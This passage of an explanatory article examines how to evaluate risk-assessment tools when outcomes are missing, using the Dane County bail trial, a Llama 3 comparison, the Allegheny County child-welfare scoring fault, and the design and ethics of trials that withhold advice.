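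In the other 89 disagreements, the judge required cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, so the outcomes are missing. At best for the PSA, none of these people would have committed a violent crime. The PSA would then have been right in all 89 cases, but would still have made 34 more errors than the judge overall (123 − 89), a difference of 3.6 percentage points. At the other extreme, all 89 would have committed a violent crime and none of the 195 did, which puts the PSA 30 points behind. That extreme is absurd, but ruling it out would take a further assumption.

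The second group narrows the uncertainty caused by missing outcomes from about 19 points to 15 or less. When the judge saw the scores, fewer people whom the PSA would have released had to pay bail, so more of their outcomes are known. Because the groups are alike, this limits how many of the 89 could have offended.

Using more detailed data and allowing for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, particularly for non-white arrestees, without a clear reduction in missed offences. The method can also evaluate an AI that was not part of the trial. When they gave the open language model Llama 3 the same information as the PSA, its recommendations were also harsher and less accurate than the judge's decisions. Llama 3 is an old model, and judges may also have had the police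 affidavit and the defence lawyer's account, so the result doesn't show how a current model with the full file would perform.

### How bad is unnecessary bail?

These error rates treat unnecessary bail and a missed offence as equally harmful. Let ℓ be the harm of one unnecessary bail divided by the harm of one missed offence. In the best case for the PSA, its 159 unnecessary bails would add 159ℓ units of harm. It would avoid the judge's 36 missed violent crimes and 89 unnecessary bails, so its extra harm compared with the judge is at least

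159ℓ − 36 − 89ℓ = 70ℓ − 36

This is positive when ℓ is above 0.51, so the judge is clearly better in this sample if unnecessary bail is more than about half as bad as a violent crime. With the finer data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was better for violent crime when ℓ was at least 0.35, and for missed court dates when it was at least 1.63. Below those values, the data couldn't settle the question. The PSA alone was never clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100. (The paper also reports that the PSA's ordinary error rate was significantly higher for missed court dates. That doesn't fit the threshold of 1.63, because an ordinary error rate uses ℓ = 1.)

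Many people would consider a violent crime more than three times as bad as needless bail, which puts ℓ below 0.35, where the trial's results are inconclusive. The violent-crime measure also puts the PSA at a disadvantage, because the PSA's recommendation takes all three risks into account. The measure counts bail as an error for someone who would have skipped court but hurt nobody.

### Right decisions that change nothing

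Under this definition, cash bail is the right decision for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if the person would also offend on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a better definition might consider both outcomes, but using it would require stronger assumptions.

Bail seems to have prevented very little offending. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the trial's final results, estimates that only about 5% of arrestees would have offended with a signature bond but not with bail, and that the judge's choice made no difference to whether the other 95% offended.

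The final results also include a simpler comparison of all the outcomes in each group. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the scores and 27% of those without. Missed court dates, violent crimes and days in jail before trial didn't differ significantly either. This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because it doesn't require guessing how a person would have behaved under another decision. It shows whether the advice changed outcomes, but not whether the judge made better predictions. Griffin and colleagues think the most likely explanations for the similar results are that bail didn't deter people and that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk arrestees.

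The final results are better evidence about the PSA than the error rates above. According to the documentation for the researchers' software on CRAN, a repository of statistical programs, the public data cover half the cases and half the follow-up period and should not be used for more than illustrating the method.

### A fault that showed child-welfare screeners the wrong scores

Child-welfare hotlines also have missing outcomes, because nobody visits the family when a screener decides a call needs no investigation. Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 based on the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home or referred again. If the placement risk scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

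The county later discovered that a fault had set some of the tool's inputs to zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. This let them study how screeners responded to real errors, which it would have been unethical to plant in calls about abused children.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
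| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |

Screeners rejected 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels, which is the catch rate if the recalculated label counts as the right answer. They rejected 34% of all "mandatory" labels, right or wrong, so their false override rate was below 34%. The gap suggests that they could recognise some wrong labels, though they would have rejected many of them anyway. They did better when scores were too low, investigating these calls about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. Scores that were too high made little difference to how often they investigated, except in the highest range.

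The recalculated score is only the prediction the tool should have made, and a low-risk family may still need a visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what social workers found. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. This supports the screeners' choices, but both figures leave out the families they decided not to investigate.

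Screeners may have made the right decision without noticing anything wrong with the score. Someone who ignored the tool completely would also investigate underestimated calls more often, because those calls involved higher risk. The screeners didn't ignore it completely. After the tool arrived, they still investigated about 45% of all calls, but they investigated more high-risk calls and fewer low-risk ones. Among calls where investigation should have been mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

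Yet screeners investigated those same calls about equally often even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If they were responding only to the displayed score, the share investigated should have risen much less when the score was too low. The tool may have encouraged screeners to read the records more closely in general, but the study can't test this.

Screeners heard the call itself and could open the county's records on the family, which still contained the correct history when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. The tool displayed only a score, not its inputs, which may have given screeners more reason to look at the records. But displaying the inputs might also have shown screeners that they were wrong.

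### Withholding advice on purpose

An organisation can set up a comparison without waiting for a fault. It can calculate and log the AI's advice for every live case before anyone decides, and have a computer randomly choose the cases in which the decision-maker sees that advice. It then follows all the cases for the same length of time.

Logging the AI's advice but hiding it from the decision-maker shows how often people agree with the AI without seeing its advice. In Dane County, they agreed in 70% of cases. Comparing outcomes between cases where people saw the advice and cases where they didn't shows whether the advice helps. The logged advice also lets researchers put bounds on how well the AI would do alone.

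The log also shows which overrides the organisation can check. The Dane County judge overrode the PSA's recommendation in 232 of the cases where the judge saw the scores. In 162 of them, the judge gave a signature bond to someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, and the court could see what happened next. The other 70 decisions were harsher than the PSA recommended, and the court couldn't check them this way. A review based only on known outcomes would therefore miss all 70.

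One weakness is that people who have worked with an AI for years may have lost some of their skill. Their decisions without its advice then show how they would perform if the AI were unavailable today, which may be worse than how they performed before they had it.

The ethical objection is that some people go without advice that might have helped them. It is easiest to answer when nobody knows whether the advice is any good, because showing it could equally do harm. James Greiner, who helped lead the trial, said in the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024) that well-meant reforms sometimes have bad effects and that credible testing is the only way to find out which ones do. In this trial, neither group was measurably better off. Withholding advice is much harder to justify when good evidence already supports it, as with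 a warning about a severe drug allergy. Consent is also difficult, because officials decide whether to run the trial while the arrestee or the child bears the risk.

Withholding advice from fewer people raises less ethical concern but makes the trial longer. The following figures assume the same variability as the Dane County results for new crimes and an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the error rate.

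| Share of cases without advice | Cases needed | People without advice | Time at about 1,900 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 8,200 | about 4,100 | 4 years |
| 10% | about 23,000 | about 2,300 | 12 years |

Outcomes also take time to measure. Dane County randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, followed people for two more years, and received the final results in January 2024. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) describes the county's plan to provide scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. Judges could therefore have used the scores for four years before the final results showed that they had made no measurable difference.

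An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. The organisation can run the new model on the logged cases and calculate bounds on its accuracy, but it would need to withhold advice again to find out how people respond to the new model.
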